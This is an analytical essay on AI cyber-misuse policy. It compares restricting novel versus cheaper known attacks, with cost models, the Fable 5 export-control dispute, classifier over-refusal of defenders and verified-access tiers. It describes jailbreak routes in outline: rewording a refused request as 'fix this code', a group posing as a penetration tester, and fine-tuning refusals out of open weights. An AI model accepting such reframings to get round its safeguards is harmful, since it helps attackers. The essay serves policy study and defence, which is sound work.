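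The number of attempts is the least certain term, because it depends on what attackers do when attacks get cheaper. Testers can measure success rates in a simulated network, and insurers and victims know something about the harm. But no laboratory test can show how many more attacks a gang will launch, or how many people will take up crime.

Suppose that every year 50 gangs each attack 200 offices like the surveyors', 5% of attacks succeed, and each success does £20,000 of damage. The annual harm is £10 million. Now suppose a new model cuts the cost of each attempt by 90% and changes nothing else.

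| How the gangs respond | Attempts per year | Annual harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are short of negotiators, so they carry on as before | 10,000 | £10 million |
| They put part of the saving into more attacks | 32,000 | £32 million |
| They spend as much as before, on cheaper attacks | 100,000 | £100 million |
| Attempts rise as fast as the number of worthwhile targets in the earlier illustration | 158,000 | £158 million |

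All four responses are plausible, and the harm differs 16-fold between the first and the last. Even a perfect measurement of the cost per attempt would not narrow that range.

Past experience doesn't settle the matter either. Cheap booters brought in many new attackers, while Mirai's new operators mostly fought over the same devices. *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman, 2026) compared surveys by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos from June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

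That is some evidence against a sudden and very large response, but these polls could miss a good deal. If 1,000 people answered each survey and 10% reported an incident in the first, the share would have to rise to about 13% in the second before the change clearly stood out from chance. The polls also covered individuals, while many of the attacks that AI makes cheaper are aimed at companies. The second poll may also have come too early to pick up the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC began to see in September.

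Developers will probably learn how attackers respond to a model only after releasing it. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company revise its risk assessment and safeguards when it sees how people misuse a model in practice. That works for a model the company hosts itself, but not for one whose weights people have already downloaded.

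## Should developers restrict models for making known attacks cheaper?

Knowing exactly how much a model cuts the cost of attacks is not enough to decide whether to restrict it. Defenders use the same models to test and repair their systems, so a restriction hinders them too, and it achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. People who agree that cheap attacks are dangerous can therefore still disagree about what a developer should do.

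Zhuo and colleagues believe that low cost and large scale make AI attackers dangerous, which fits the cost criterion. But they have little faith in restricting models, because an attacker running an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) can remove its trained refusals with a little extra training, unmonitored. They want defenders to build attacking agents, confine them to monitored test networks, and use the findings to train agents that only defend.

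### The case for restricting only new attacks

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. Three days later, the US government put export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the researchers' paper and described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to "fix this code". They then manually turned its answers, in several steps, into scripts that test whether a patch works. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to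 exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

If only new kinds of attack justify restrictions, there was nothing here to restrict. Moussouris also argues that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If she is right, almost any good coding model makes attacks cheaper, and a rule against that would cover the whole industry.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it within days, according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said Fable 5 could demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, but only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into a complete attack that runs by itself. His distinction is close to the novelty criterion but not identical, since an automated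 attack may consist entirely of familiar steps. Stamos and Moussouris both work for companies that sell security products or services, and Anthropic chose to show Moussouris the paper.

The argument from coding models proves less than it seems to, because a developer can leave an ability in place and restrict some of its uses. A request to fix the missing length check in one's own gateway software is different from a request to run an exploit against 5,000 gateways, even if both draw on the same knowledge. The argument does show that a cost threshold needs a large minimum saving, or every model will cross it.

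Supporters of the novelty criterion can also argue that safeguards are limited and should focus on the worst outcomes. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests a day to exploit known flaws, 100 of them from criminals, and a filter blocks 90% of criminal requests and 10% of legitimate ones. It blocks 90 criminal requests and 990 legitimate ones, or 11 legitimate requests for each criminal one. If the model receives 200 requests a day for new exploits against hardened targets, 20 of them from criminals, the same filter blocks 18 criminal requests and 18 legitimate ones, or one legitimate request for each criminal one. The ratio is higher for known flaws because so much legitimate security work involves them.

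Known kinds of attack can cause the worst outcomes. The Change Healthcare attack began with stolen credentials and cost the company's owner about $3 billion. A developer that reserves its safeguards for novel attacks assumes that novelty is a good guide to severity, which the record only partly supports.

Known attacks have known defences, which is the remaining argument against restriction. Britain's NCSC judged that basic good practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November 2026. These defences help anyone who uses them, but they don't protect the surveyors, who have ignored a patch for three months, or their clients, whose files are on the server and who had no say in when to patch it.

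### The case for counting cheap attacks

If the aim is to reduce harm, it shouldn't matter whether the technique is old. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position, treating cyberattacks as an existing risk that AI makes worse and recommending thresholds on the increase. It recommends measuring that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

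Suppose ordinary ransomware costs a country £5 billion a year and a model would raise that by 10%, or £500 million. Suppose the model would also raise the yearly chance of an unprecedented £50 billion attack from 0.1% to 0.5%, adding £200 million of expected harm. The ransomware would then deserve more attention. If the chance rose to 2% instead, the added harm would be £950 million, and the unprecedented attack would deserve more. Nobody can estimate such a small probability well enough to tell 0.5% from 2%, so the principle of comparing expected harm is sound but often won't settle which danger to put first.

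The best evidence for the cost criterion is that known methods cause most losses. That evidence comes from years when zero-days were scarce, though, so past losses will be a poor guide to future ones if models make zero-days plentiful.

Both arguments also leave out a step. A developer needs to know how much harm its restriction would *prevent*, and that can be a small part of a large total:

benefit of a restriction = harm it prevents − value of the defensive work it stops

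A restriction on ransomware scores well here, since few defenders need to write any. Restrictions on testing networks score much worse.

### What each criterion would block

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four classes. *Prohibited* uses include ransomware, self-spreading programs and sabotage of water or power systems. *High-risk dual use* covers steps in a break-in, such as exploiting a flaw, guessing passwords in bulk or moving from one machine to the next. *Low-risk dual use* tends to be defensive, and *benign* use is ordinary maintenance. Anthropic intends to block the first two classes and allow much of the third. The table compares some requests from each class with strict versions of the two criteria.

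| Request | Anthropic's class | Novelty criterion | Cost criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Write ransomware of a familiar kind | Prohibited | Allow | Restrict |
| Break into a gateway through last year's flaw | High-risk dual use | Allow | Restrict |
| Find a flaw that other widely available models miss | High-risk dual use | Restrict | Restrict if the saving is large |
| Scan the internet for gateways of one make | Low-risk dual use | Allow | Perhaps restrict in bulk |
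| Find a flaw that existing tools already detect | Low-risk dual use | Allow | Perhaps restrict in bulk |
| Install the gateway's patch | Benign | Allow | Allow |

If developers restricted only new kinds of attack, a model could write ordinary ransomware, which none of the advocates above asks for. Restricting anything that makes known attacks cheaper could block routine scanning. Anthropic's classes avoid both results because they depend mainly on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a request.

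Penetration testing is the hard case because attackers and defenders make the same requests. Suppose the surveyors hire a tester, who tries last year's exploit on the gateway, gains administrator rights and looks for a route to the file server. A ransomware gang would take the same steps, and the only difference is that the surveyors agreed to the test. Anthropic likewise says that what matters is who is doing the work and with what authorisation. A model cannot verify either from the request. The user can claim to be a tester, as the Chinese espionage group did with Claude in 2025, and a letter of permission is easy to forge. Anthropic therefore expects to block penetration testing on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit such work to known good actors.

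The novelty criterion would spare the tester, but it would spare the gang as well.

### Who pays for the caution

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it blocks a large fraction of requests even in the low-risk class.

Anthropic widened the margin further to resolve the June dispute. It trained a new classifier that stops the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. So Anthropic made defensive work harder in order to block behaviour that it said weaker models could reproduce.

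Moussouris called this "friendly fire" in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*. She wants to remove only the safeguards most likely to obstruct defenders or drive up computing costs. Other companies' customers had similar complaints. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models by August. The damage is hard to estimate because neither Anthropic nor Moussouris gives a figure for the repairs that defenders abandoned or delayed, and a defender who falls back on a slightly weaker model may lose only some time.

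Developers mainly respond by checking who the user is. In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for approved defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate filters that screen other customers' requests. Daybreak Red gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security research that refuses less often. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option complied with requests for advanced work, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits.

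| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol itself still refused. OpenAI gives penetration testing of live systems as an example. Blue is meant for other work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware, so the surveyors' tester would need Red. (The figures measure willingness, and a completed request is not necessarily a working attack.)

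To get access, users must prove their identity, accept monitoring and limits on what they do, and make legal declarations. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes it much harder for a thief to use a stolen password. This is sensible, because many attackers in Anthropic's cases were using other people's access. None of these checks proves that a network's owner has agreed to a test, which is presumably why OpenAI keeps monitoring users after approving them.

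Verified access makes a strict policy on cheap attacks easier to defend, because professionals face fewer restrictions. It works less well for small organisations. OpenAI doesn't approve applicants automatically, and it judges them partly on how much they could strengthen security in general, which hardly favours a contractor who looks after a dozen local offices. Moussouris expects that most of the organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos. OpenAI's partnerships with 16 security companies, including Cisco and Sophos, may reach some of them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* explains that customers can use the models through services they already buy.

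### If another model will do it anyway

The letter Stamos organised said Kimi 2.7, a Chinese model, could do what had alarmed the government about Fable 5. This is the marginal-risk objection, which holds that if attackers can already get the same help from a cheap model that nobody controls, one developer's restriction mainly affects its honest customers.

How much damage a restriction prevents depends on how many attackers switch to another model and how well that model works. Suppose criminals using a model would do £100 million of damage a year. The developer shuts them out, 70% move to an open model that is 90% as effective, and the rest give up. The damage falls to £63 million, so the restriction prevents £37 million. If all of them moved to an equally effective model, the restriction would prevent nothing.

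*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) sets out the conditions that must hold for the second result. Attackers must know that the less protected model exists and can do the job. They must be able to switch to it easily, though running an open model takes equipment and some skill. And the two models together must be no more useful than one, which the GovAI researchers consider unlikely. For instance, an attacker might ask a strong hosted model to explain a difficult piece of code, a request that looks innocent, and then use an open model that never refuses to carry out the break-in. PayPal's ban on the booter vDOS suggests that even a small inconvenience can put off casual offenders, but professional gangs are harder to deter.

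A more general reply is that every developer can use the same excuse. Imagine five companies with equally capable hosted models, and attackers who will use whichever one is unrestricted. As long as one company leaves its model unrestricted, each of the others can truthfully say that restricting its own would prevent nothing. If they all act on that reasoning, no model is restricted, although all five companies together could have shut the attackers out. Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom, in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. They note that the same argument would sound odd from an airline that wanted to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

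Small increases can also accumulate. In a forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, ten hypothetical companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. At that rate, the risk would more than triple in a year. One commenter objected that such sums overcount when several systems could each cause the same disaster, and the post's author accepted the point. The example still shows why someone has to track the total. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers don't consistently state which baseline they use, which makes the total harder to track.

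This reply is weaker when a model's weights are public. The five companies could still agree on a restriction, or a government could impose one, but once one company has published its model's weights, the other four can't undo it. The marginal-risk objection is therefore much stronger when a downloadable model already offers the restricted capability than when only a careless competitor does.

It also applies to new capabilities, but later. Moussouris expects many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months, so restricting either kind of ability mostly delays attackers. Delay helps more against new attacks. If attackers have to wait six months for a model that finds zero-days, software makers can use those months to find and fix the flaws first. The surveyors already have a patch, and they may well not install it in another six months. I think this is a better argument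 for the novelty criterion than any claim that cheap attacks are harmless.

 

The companies' own rules allow for this objection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen developers with safety frameworks in October 2025 took competitors' models into account in some way. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition slows a race to the bottom, but the least careful company still determines how far safeguards can fall. Google DeepMind may also accept weaker protection of a model's weights if public models with similar abilities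 are less secure.

These judgements are hard to make because a company can test what a competitor's model will answer but can't see how closely the competitor watches accounts or how quickly it closes them. It may therefore underrate the competitor's safeguards and relax its own without good reason. OpenAI's conditions may also change, since it was preparing a new version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

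### Tiers, a single threshold, or the police

A developer can set one tier of safeguards for models that make known attacks cheaper and a stricter tier for models that enable new kinds of attack, as OpenAI does with High (safeguards before release) and Critical (during development too). The developer then doesn't have to decide whether the two dangers are equally bad. This works only if the lower tier's safeguards don't hinder defenders too much, and judging by the refusal rates of 2026, they easily can.

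Google DeepMind's single threshold on expected harm is simpler, because it measures a thousand small attacks and one enormous attack in the same units. The company can still adapt its safeguards to each case, and may consider how often people have tried to misuse similar models. But expected harm is hard to estimate. When plausible guesses about how criminals will respond to a lower price differ 16-fold, a developer that wants to release a model can probably find a defensible estimate below the threshold.

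The third option is to restrict models only for new attacks and deal with cheap, known ones by watching accounts and prosecuting criminals. *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, describes punishing the user and leaving the tool alone as Washington's established approach. It suits mass attacks because the scale that makes them profitable also makes them conspicuous. A single request to test a gateway may be legitimate, but an account that tries 5,000 gateways belonging to thousands of unrelated firms in one night is clearly attacking them. A zero-day used once against a ministry leaves no such pattern, so developers have more reason to block the request for it in advance.

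Developers already restrict much of this use. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes monitoring across its products, with penalties that depend partly on how severe the misuse is and whether it is repeated. For Astra, OpenAI added a stricter setting that refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Attackers can respond by spreading their work over many accounts or stealing other people's. Prosecution is even slower, and its effect on booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, seldom lasted.

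A company whose framework doesn't cover cheap attacks could also cut its monitoring budget without breaking any commitment. So for hosted models, it makes more sense to create a lower tier with account monitoring as its main requirement than to rely on monitoring without such a tier. A developer that publishes its model's weights has no accounts to monitor, so it has to decide before release how to handle cheap attacks.
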